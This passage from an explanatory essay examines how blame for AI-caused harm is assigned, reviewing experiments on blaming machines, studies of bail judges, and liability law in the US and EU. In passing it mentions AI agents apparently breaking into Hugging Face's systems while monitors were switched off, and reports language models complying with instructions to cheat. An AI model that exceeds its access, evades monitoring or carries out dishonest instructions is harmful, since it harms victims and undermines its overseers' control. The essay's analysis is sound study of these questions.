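To get beyond both labels, an investigator would need to know who made each of these choices and what each person knew. The Pentagon's report may contain some of that information. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months, but advisers to Hegseth planned to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to compel the report's release, including one that would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to send it to the House Armed Services Committee. The Pentagon would still control when those 30 days begin, because it decides when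 the report is complete.

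## What experiments show about blaming the machine

Blaming its software does an organisation little good if the public still blames its managers. We can't tell from real cases whether the excuse works, because we can't see how people would have reacted if the organisation had explained the same harm differently. Researchers can approximate this by describing the same harm with and without a machine, then comparing whom people blame.

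The experiments address three separate questions: whether people blame a machine for a harm, whether doing so makes them blame humans less, and whether people in charge behave worse when they have a machine to blame. People can blame both the machine and the humans, and those in charge may behave worse whether or not the public would accept the excuse.

### Do people blame machines?

Many people blame the machine when an automated decision does harm. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three experiments with 1,153 people in the United States. Participants read an invented story in which an AI system either rejected a job applicant or gave a patient low priority in an emergency room. They rated, on a seven-point scale, how much blame the system, its developer and the organisation using it deserved.

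How much participants blamed the system depended mostly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. In written comments, 417 participants stressed the machine's part in the decision or called it blameworthy, and they blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. The 174 participants whose comments rejected the idea of blaming software gave the system almost no blame.

In versions where the system's stated reason for its decision was Taylor's sex or race, participants put more blame on the developer and the organisation, but no more on the system. They seem to have held the humans to a standard of fairness that they did not apply to software.

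Participants had nothing at stake, and the link between their comments and their ratings is only a correlation. To test one possible cause directly, Lima and colleagues told some participants that the system had learned without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how independent they thought the system was, so the test could not show much.

People can blame an AI system more when it is given a human personality. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports an experiment in which 163 participants read stories based on real incidents, including Stanford's vaccine list. Some participants read versions that gave the system human details. The vaccine algorithm, for example, became Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and has a dog. These participants rated the system about 0.7 points more at fault, on a seven-point scale, than those who read a plain description.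 The effect was small, and because of a technical problem, most participants saw only one of the two stories Joo had planned.

A detail such as a dog has no bearing on who chose the vaccine priorities. A juror should therefore be wary if a company calls its system by a human name and talks about what it "wanted", because this can shift blame towards the system without adding evidence about who was at fault.

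People may also feel less strongly about a machine's mistakes. In *Blame games*, an experiment with 250 participants, errors by human agents provoked stronger negative emotions than errors by AI agents, whether the error was minor or severe. An organisation could benefit from this weaker reaction even if everyone still blamed its managers.

### Does blaming the machine protect people?

The results depend partly on how researchers ask about responsibility. In two of Joo's three studies, participants had to divide 100 per cent of the responsibility among the system, its programmer, the company and others. One of these studies, with 180 participants, also measured how much of a mind people saw in the system, on a seven-point scale. For each extra point, the system's share was 3.8 percentage points higher and the company's about 3 points lower.

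But when shares of blame must add up to 100, a rise in one party's share must lower another's. When Joo let people rate each party separately, the company received no less blame. The other study with a fixed total, which had 101 participants, also found a smaller share for the company, but the result was barely significant. It came from a one-sided test, which checks for a change in only one direction (p = 0.045). The more usual two-sided test would have given about 0.09, which researchers don't normally treat as significant.

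In real life, blame has no fixed total, so a tenant can blame the software and still be just as angry with the director of benefits. In Lima and colleagues' experiments, participants who stressed the machine's role blamed its developer slightly more than other participants did (by about a third of a point).

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) found, in an experiment with real money, that delegating to a machine gave people some protection from blame. At a German university in 2019, 149 participants each solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether another person's bonus would depend on their own answers or on an agent's. For some the agent was a fellow participant, and for others it was a program designed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Each participant could then raise or lower the pay of the person who had made this choice for them, by up to €4. They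 set an amount for every combination of choice and outcome before learning what had happened.

| Average change to pay after a failure | Did the task themselves | Delegated it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent was a program | +€0.85 | +€1.30 | €0.44 |
| Agent was a person | +€0.73 | +€0.83 | €0.10 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) After a failure, delegating to a program raised the average reward by 44 cents, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.041). Delegating to a person made no significant difference. The sums are all positive because participants on average rewarded even those who had failed them, so using the program slightly increased a reward rather than reducing a punishment.

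Feier and colleagues don't report the test needed to conclude that machines protect people better than human agents do. They compared delegating with not delegating within each group, but that conclusion depends on the difference between the 44 cents and the 10 cents. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence of an effect, though it is a reason to look for one.

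Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, found no such protection for judges. They registered their predictions in advance and surveyed two representative American samples totaling 2,765 people. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

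People who read that an algorithm had recommended probation blamed the algorithm, but they also blamed the judge more than if the judge had decided alone, by about 0.8 of a point on a ten-point scale. A judge who rejected the algorithm's advice to imprison the driver received about half a point more blame. Whether the advice came from software or a person made no significant difference.

In a follow-up with 1,423 people, the increases were smaller and no longer significant. The safest reading is that following the algorithm neither protected the judge nor did the judge much harm. Some participants thought a judge who followed the algorithm had failed to use their own judgement, and one commented that judges "hold the office". This resembles the view that a person can be accountable because of their role. The follow-up also has a weakness, because Ozer and colleagues excluded about 60 per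 cent of respondents for failing an attention check.

*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) summarises a study that provides evidence on the other side. The study used scenarios from courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare in which the result suggested racial bias. Participants held the human less responsible when an AI system had contributed to the decision, by about as much as when a human adviser had contributed. The summary gives no sample size or figures, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

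A newer study found that working with an AI system can increase a person's share of the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants. Participants imagined that a two-member team at a bank had mishandled loans, for example by discriminating against applicants, and that it was unclear which member was at fault. They gave the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person. They did this even when they imagined being the human member.

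Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the result to perceived autonomy. They suggest that people see an AI system as confined to its instructions, and so assume that its human partner had the real choice. This would help explain how a human operator becomes a moral crumple zone. But the researchers did not register their predictions in advance, and all four experiments involved bank loans.

### Why the studies of blame disagree

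| Study | Whom the researchers compared the human with | Could the human overrule the machine? | Blame on the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | Someone who did the task alone | No, once they had delegated | Lower |
| Ozer and colleagues | A judge who decided alone | Yes | Not lower |
| MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy | A decision-maker without AI advice | Apparently | Lower |
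| Nyilasy and colleagues | Someone working with another person | Unclear | Higher |

Some of the disagreement between experiments disappears once we look at what they compare. Suppose people give a loan officer 70 points of blame when she makes a bad decision alone, 60 when she makes it with an AI system and 50 when she makes it with a colleague. She gets less blame with the AI system than alone, but more than with a colleague. A study could therefore accurately report that AI reduces blame or that it increases blame, depending on which comparison it made.

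The power to overrule the machine may explain more. Feier's participants could do nothing about the program's mistakes once they had handed over the task, whereas the judge could have sent the driver to prison. This can't be the whole explanation, because the decision-makers in the MIT scenarios apparently had the same power and still received less blame. One guess is that people who suspect racial bias see the use of a supposedly neutral system as evidence that the human didn't intend the bias.

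It also matters whom people are judging and what is at stake. A judge has public duties that a fellow student solving puzzles doesn't. Feier's participants decided how much real money a stranger would receive, but the harm they judged was a lost bonus. Participants in the other studies considered more serious harms, including a death in Ozer's, but their answers affected nobody. None of these studies closely resembles a trial or a board meeting, where the people assigning blame have seen the evidence and know their decision will have consequences.

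A larger gap is that participants in these four studies learned of the machine's involvement from the researchers, not from someone blaming the machine. People might be more suspicious if they heard the same fact from a manager who stands to benefit, or a confident manager might persuade them. The studies therefore test whether a machine's involvement affects blame, which is only part of the scapegoat claim.

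### When staff blame the chatbot

Chen, Yang and Fu (2025), in *AI as A Scapegoat*, are studying people who do blame the machine. Their data come from a Chinese company that uses a chatbot alongside human staff on Taobao, an online marketplace. According to the website Business Fundas, the company makes smart bathroom fittings, and its chatbot joins a conversation whenever a human agent takes more than two seconds to reply. If a customer then complains about a wrong delivery date, the agent can say the chatbot made the mistake.

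The researchers have sales records and three months of conversations from 2024. They used a language model to find conversations in which an agent blamed the chatbot, and three postgraduates checked 200 of its labels. They expect the excuse to make customers feel better about the agent but less likely to buy from the company, because a technical fault seems likely to happen again. These are still predictions, and Business Fundas reports that the full analysis is under way.

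If the predictions are right, a company that rewards agents for customer satisfaction may be encouraging them to blame its own chatbot. Unlike the invented scenarios, the study will involve real customers and purchases. But the chatbot will sometimes have been at fault, so an agent who blames it may be telling the truth. To measure scapegoating, the researchers would need to separate those conversations from the ones where the agent made the mistake.

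### Blame as a clue

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that investigators shouldn't dismiss the public's habit of blaming AI. Their article is an opinion piece, not an experiment. They agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible, but they think the way people blame it can help to locate the human failure. They describe three kinds of complaint:

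- "I don't know how it works" suggests that designers failed to make the system understandable.
- "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that the organisation took too much authority away from people.
- "It should never allow that" suggests that the outcome broke a moral or safety standard.

If caseworkers at the benefits agency mostly wrote in a file of complaints that they couldn't change a result, an investigator should look at who removed their power to do so. But Joo's participants blamed a system more when it had a name and hobbies, and Lima's did not blame a system more when it discriminated. Blame directed at a machine can therefore reflect how a company presents it or what people believe about software in general, so an investigator should treat it as a lead and check it against the records.

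### Does a machine to hide behind change behaviour?

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when they can have a machine do it for them. In their first experiment, 597 Americans each saw ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for every point reported. Reporting honestly would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

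Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest instructed a program to report for them, in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule saying what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

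A participant who used rules to make the program cheat had to spell out the lie, for example by telling it to report a six whenever the die showed a two, while someone using the dial only had to ask for profit. The researchers had predicted that people would cheat more when they could avoid spelling out the lie, but they had not expected honesty to fall even among people who wrote explicit rules.

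The 15 per cent figure is close to chance. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest about 14 per cent of the time. The main results still held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls instead. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

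In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. By the participants' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between those for the human and those for the machine. When the instructions asked for full cheating, about half of the people who received them refused, even though the researchers paid them to comply, but the language models overwhelmingly complied.

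An employer who replaces a clerk with a model may therefore lose someone who would have refused. Prohibitions in the instructions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective prohibitions were forceful and named the specific task, which makes them hard to apply across a whole organisation. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may comply at different rates.

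The stakes were only a few cents, and nobody in the die game suffered an obvious loss. Köbis and colleagues partly addressed this in a fourth study, which compared human and machine agents again, using a tax evasion game. A more important limit for the scapegoat claim is that nobody was there to assign blame. Participants may have cheated more because vague instructions let them feel honest, not because they were thinking of a future excuse.

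Other experiments suggest that delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. Feier's participants delegated to the program more often than to a person (56 per cent against 46 per cent), but chance could explain the difference. Participants who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate, which is a sensible reason for doing so. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperative behaviour when people delegated in a game about avoiding a shared loss.

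The form of the instruction seems to matter more than the presence of a machine. A benefits director who wants to refuse eligible tenants has to state that openly if she writes a rule, but if the software has a setting for savings, she can turn it up and leave the details to the system. So the lack of an improper rule doesn't show that she is blameless.

### Kentucky's judges

Bail decisions in Kentucky provide evidence about real officials. Judges there had long seen a score for each defendant's risk. In June 2011 they also began to receive a recommendation, but only for defendants whose score was below a cut-off, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter entry on the research. Because the judges already knew the scores, the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant, so any change in their decisions must have had another cause.

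*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that a recommendation for lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. A 2024 version of the paper put the increase at 50 per cent, so the estimate depends somewhat on the analysis. Albright suggests that judges have less to fear from a mistake when they follow a recommendation, because they can say that they took official advice if a released defendant commits a crime.

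Albright's results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Judges might also have treated the recommendation as the state's preferred policy, or followed it out of automation bias. According to her slides, judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same score.

A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk assessment reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. This seems to conflict with Albright's result, but the two can both be true. Albright measured the effect in marginal cases, where a small influence can change the decision, while the brief measured overall rates, which include many defendants whose treatment no recommendation would change.

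Elections are another test of whether judges respond to the threat of blame. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little. This fits the idea that judges feel safer when they agree with the algorithm. But voters may favour detention, so the judges might have become tougher even without an algorithm.

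Ozer's survey suggests that the public gives judges no credit for following an algorithm, yet Albright's judges may have expected some. Both can be true, because an official who wrongly believes a score will protect them still has a reason to follow it. Officials may also care more about newspapers, colleagues or a disciplinary body than about the people who answer surveys. In a particular case, the best evidence that an official followed a score for protection would be something they wrote before the harm, such as an email saying the score would protect them from blame if the decision went wrong.

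## Assigning legal liability

A court can't give an AI system a percentage of the responsibility for a harm, as Joo's participants could, because nobody can sue the system and it has no money. Any compensation has to come from a person or an organisation. To get it, a claimant chooses whom to sue, proves what that type of claim requires and answers the defences. The court then divides the loss, and the defendants' contracts may divide it again.

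### Choosing a defendant and a type of claim

*It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, lists four parties commonly involved when an AI agent does harm: the developer who trained the model, the vendor who turned it into a product, the business that used it and the employee who started it. In the benefit case, the tenant could consider claims against the supplier, the agency and the clerk. She would gain little by suing the clerk, since employers are generally liable for mistakes that staff make at work and are better able to pay. Claims against public bodies often follow special rules, so she may have to appeal against the refusal first.

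Claimants are also suing less obvious defendants. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal court in California let a job applicant proceed with a claim that Workday, which sells AI hiring software, was liable for discrimination as the employer's agent, but the ruling did not find that Workday had discriminated. Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

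Dickinson Wright points out that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent. This makes it harder for a company to blame the program. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was pursuing his own business when he did the harm, but a company can't make that argument about a tool.

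The type of claim determines what the claimant has to prove.

| Type of claim | What the claimant usually has to prove | Difficulty when software did the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, took less than reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable loss | The defendant holds most of the evidence about testing and warnings |
| Product liability | The product was defective and the defect caused the damage | Courts have only begun to treat AI systems as products |
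| Contract | The defendant made an agreement and broke it | Usually small, because American law can bind a company to a deal its software made |
| Computer crime | The defendant intentionally or knowingly got into a computer without permission | Perhaps nobody at the company knew what the agent was doing |

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

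Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims body in British Columbia. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. Relying on it caused Moffatt a loss.

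The third element might have been hard to prove, because Moffatt knew nothing about how the airline had built or tested the chatbot. But Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about this, and the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. Air Canada had argued that the correct rule was on another page, which the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

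Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Dickinson Wright, like many others, reports his interpretation as the airline's own argument. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

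Moffatt received C$650.88, the difference between the fares paid and the reduced fares, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The ruling clearly rejects the excuse, but it is a weak precedent because a small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never supplied a copy of them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the company. It also didn't consider the case of a company that had tested its chatbot carefully and still could not have foreseen the answer.

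### Google's search summaries

A German ruling extends liability further, because it depends less on whether the company was careless. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains the decision, issued by a regional court in Munich and dated 28 May 2026. Connor (2026) reported it for the broadcaster DW in June, in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams under changing names.

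German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to the content of other people's websites, liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly liable instead, because the summary combined its sources into a new account and made claims that appeared in none of them. Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, so the court treated the statements as Google's own.

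Google could not rely on the lighter duties of search engines either. Earlier courts had not required search engines to check every page, because people could not use the internet without them. The Munich court reasoned that links already make the internet usable and that people don't need the overview as well. It also rejected the argument that users should verify what they read, because the overview looked like a complete answer and had no visible warning.

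The court granted an interim injunction, which orders Google to stop making the false claims but doesn't award the publisher any money. Google told reporters that the decision was "not yet final" and that it would appeal, according to Security Management. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar conclusions under different statutes, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice can review the question in an appeal from Hamm. Vetrugno concludes that any company that serves the public through a generative system is now responsible for the system's output. German law may be heading that way, but it's too early to conclude that before the Federal Court of Justice has ruled.

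In both rulings, the judges held the companies liable because the companies had made the systems available to the public and were in charge of them. The judges did not find that an employee had chosen the false words, so a finding of liability is poor evidence that somebody at the company determined the output or meant it to appear.

### The defence that California removed

California enacted a similar rule in AB 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. When a plaintiff alleges that AI harmed them, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm".

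Under the section, a defendant can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault (share of the blame) of any other person or entity.

Suppose one of the carers refused by the lending model sues the lender in California. The lender can't defend itself by saying that the model produced the parking rule on its own. But it can show what precautions it took and argue that no reasonable lender would have found the rule. The fact that nobody chose the rule can therefore still be evidence about foreseeability.

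The section doesn't create liability without fault. A carer who sues for negligence still has to prove that the lender was careless, and she may lose if it wasn't, so the law removes an excuse without closing the responsibility gap. The reference to a "person or entity" also suggests that a defendant can't ask the jury to assign a share of fault to the software. A juror who thinks the system was 40 per cent to blame would have to decide which people or companies are responsible for that 40 per cent.

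### Defective software in the European Union

For some kinds of harm, the EU is extending its strict liability for defective products to software through the revised Product Liability Directive. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a person who has suffered damage must prove that a defect caused it, but not that anyone was at fault. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), software counts as a product even if customers use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

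A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can take into account whether the product keeps learning after release. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the cause was an update under its control or the lack of a necessary safety update.

Suppose a symptom-checking app tells a man that his chest pain is indigestion, and he has a heart attack at home. He is unlikely to understand the model well enough to show what went wrong. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists several presumptions that could help him. A court may presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. It may presume causation if the product is defective and the defect typically causes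 that kind of damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer avoids liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. It would not be enough for the app's maker to show that its own staff had missed the problem. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several other states have chosen to keep this defence, while Finland's draft law leaves it out, so the maker might win in Germany and lose in Finland on the same facts.

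The directive covers much less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used exclusively for work. The French article *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

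Most of the harms in the earlier cases would therefore fall outside the directive. The tenant lost a benefit, the carers lost loans and Moffatt lost part of a fare. The Munich publisher and Hugging Face are companies. A patient would have a better chance if she could show that a software defect led to her early discharge and that the discharge injured her.

#### How far member states have got

The directive has no direct effect in these disputes, so each country has to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market or into service from that date. The original text left out products released on 9 December itself, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a correction now includes them. Products released earlier stay under the old rules, even if they do harm years later.

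Reed Smith, another law firm, checked all 27 states in late summer.

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

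Germany has since adopted its new act, which it published on 27 October, so at least four states had adopted laws by early December. Others may have done so since Reed Smith's survey. Ireland's government expected to meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The German act should be especially useful to investigators. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, as well as suppliers and regulators outside the lawsuit. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Before the other side sees any source code or training data, an independent expert can assess whether it needs to stay confidential. Suppliers will therefore find it harder to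 hide the cause of a harm behind trade secrecy, one of the barriers that Nissenbaum and her colleagues described.

#### The directive that the Commission withdrew

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence and other fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, which would have helped with some of the harms that product liability leaves out. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

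Italy has filled part of the gap itself. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to claim directly from the defendant's liability insurer.

### A US bill on hacking by AI agents

The Hugging Face breach exposed a weakness in American hacking law. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without permission and lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000. If nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break in or knew they were doing so, it's hard to show the company acted intentionally.

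On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would make people and companies liable for hacking by AI agents. MeriTalk's headline, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, wrongly implies that the agents themselves would be liable. The bill would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

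MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley wants to hold companies liable when they design agents recklessly and users liable when they deploy them recklessly. This standard requires recklessness, although his description of the principle, "if you break it, you pay for it", sounds like strict liability. Under a rule like this, lawyers would ask about the same facts that matter in the Hugging Face case, such as the warnings of 27 June and 5 July and the monitors that OpenAI left switched off.

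The bill was still a proposal on 9 November, when Dickinson Wright discussed what would happen if it passed. It covers only hacking, so it would not help a tenant or a borrower. Hawley has also introduced a broader bill with Senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, it would let people bring a federal product liability claim when an AI system causes harm. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, so he might veto either bill if Congress passed it.

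### How contracts move the loss

Some AI companies are using contracts to push liability towards their customers. Meta's new Commercial Terms would have made business customers "solely responsible" for the risks of its AI features from 30 October 2026 (National Law Review, *Meta's New Commercial Terms*). Meta paused the terms after a backlash (Manic, *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms*, 10 November 2026). A business should therefore check which version it accepted before assuming that the clause applies.

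The National Law Review also describes an indemnity in Meta's Business AI Terms, which is a promise by the customer to cover claims against Meta, including lawyers' fees, that arise from the customer's use of an AI agent. If a shop's agent misstated its refund policy, as Air Canada's chatbot misstated the fare rules, the shop might have to compensate the buyer and also pay for Meta's defence.

A release is different, because the customer gives up its own right to sue. OpenAI revised its terms for ChatGPT's Business Hub on 18 November, after lawyers complained that the first version could block unrelated claims. Businesses still release claims arising from their own AI agent on the service, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan also leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

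#### Dividing a loss of $100,000

Suppose a clinic in the United States uses an AI agent to order supplies. An outside contractor gives it a badly worded instruction, and the agent cancels another company's delivery, costing that company $100,000. A jury finds the clinic, as deployer, 50 per cent at fault for giving the agent too much access, the developer 30 per cent for ignoring reports of similar cancellations, and the contractor, as user, 20 per cent for the instruction. The clinic's contract has an indemnity that covers claims against the developer.

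| Party | Share of fault | Pays without the indemnity | Pays with the indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | 50% | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Developer | 30% | $30,000 | $0 |
| User | 20% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | 100% | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The indemnity makes the clinic pay the developer's $30,000 share but doesn't change the finding that the developer was 30 per cent at fault. If it also covers legal fees and the developer spends $40,000 on lawyers, the clinic, which was responsible for half the harm, would pay a total of $120,000, more than the victim lost.

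The victim did not sign that contract, so they can still claim from the developer. If the clinic goes bankrupt, the developer has to pay its own $30,000 and probably won't recover it.

Suppose instead that the contractor can't pay. If each defendant owes only its own share, the victim receives $80,000 and bears the remaining $20,000 loss. If the defendants are jointly and severally liable, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from any one of them, and that defendant can then seek contributions from the others. If the clinic and the developer split the contractor's $20,000 in proportion to their fault, the clinic pays $62,500 and the developer $37,500. With the indemnity, the clinic pays all $100,000. The rule varies by jurisdiction, so the same percentages can produce very different payments.

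The result also changes if the user is the victim. A user who lost $100,000 and was 20 per cent at fault would typically recover $80,000, because courts usually reduce an award by the claimant's share of the fault.

Anyone judging a scapegoat claim should look at the findings of fault as well as the payments. Courts may not enforce every indemnity, and many disputes settle without any findings, so a party may have paid only because it had the weaker contract.

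### Is negligence law enough?

People who think existing law is enough can point to Moffatt, who won without a lawyer or a special AI statute. Dickinson Wright argues that American law already covers harm caused by agents through negligence, contract, product liability and consumer protection. Negligence law also treats careful companies differently from careless ones. If the lender tested its model properly and nobody could have found the parking rule, it seems unfair to treat that lender like one that ignored a warning.

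European opponents of new rules add that companies already have enough to comply with. Stanciuc reports that in a parliamentary debate in October 2026, the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari said the EU had a full rulebook in the AI Act. This argument is weak on compensation, because the Act mainly sets rules for preventing harm, and a fine paid to a regulator doesn't reimburse the victim. Parts of the Act are also not yet in force.

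The main weakness of negligence law is that negligence is expensive to prove. Moffatt had a screenshot that contradicted the airline's website. The carers would need test results, old versions of the model and an expert to explain them, which could easily cost more than a small loan. A company could therefore be careless in thousands of cases and rarely have to pay damages.

Supporters of strict liability want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. The Green politician Kim van Sparrentak compared a harmful AI system to a phone charger that explodes. Nobody, she argued, would excuse the charger's manufacturer because it was innovating. Sam Altman has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

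Strict liability can affect whether a company uses a risky system at all. Suppose the lender earns an extra $60,000 a year by letting its model update itself weekly. Without careful testing, the updates do $90,000 of harm to applicants. Testing costs $30,000 and reduces the harm to $40,000. The table assumes that every victim can sue and that courts consider careful testing reasonable.

| Lender's choice | Lender's gain or loss under negligence | Lender's gain or loss under strict liability |
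|---|---|---|
| Weekly updates without testing | −$30,000 | −$30,000 |
| Weekly updates with testing | +$30,000 | −$10,000 |
| No weekly updates | $0 | $0 |

Under negligence law, the lender tests its updates, keeps the $30,000 and leaves applicants with $40,000 of harm. Under strict liability, it must pay for that harm, so it gives up weekly updates. That is the better result if nobody else benefits from the updates, because the harm and the testing together cost $10,000 more than the lender earns from them.

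But if the updates also bring other applicants $25,000 of benefits that the lender can't charge for, they do more good than harm, and strict liability would still make the lender stop making them. This is the serious version of the argument about innovation, and it is strongest for systems that mostly benefit people other than the company.

Lawmakers can fix much of the problem of proof without adopting strict liability. Italy's presumption of causation and access to evidence would help the carers, though they would still have to show fault. But these measures don't help when a company has taken every reasonable precaution. Lawmakers must then either leave the loss with the victim or make the company pay even though it wasn't at fault. Making the company pay seems fairer for physical injuries from products sold in large numbers, because the manufacturer can insure against them and spread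 the cost over its customers. The case for strict liability is less clear for financial losses, which can be very large and hard to predict.

Strict liability may also reveal less about who was to blame. In a negligence case, the carers would want to know who read the analyst's report on 1 March and why the lender kept running the model. If they only had to prove that the model was defective, the lender could pay them without anyone outside the company learning that the report existed.

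## Arranging a decision so that responsibility stays with named people

Tenants and borrowers should not need a lawsuit to find out who made a decision about them. An organisation can name the people responsible before it switches a system on, but many have not done so.

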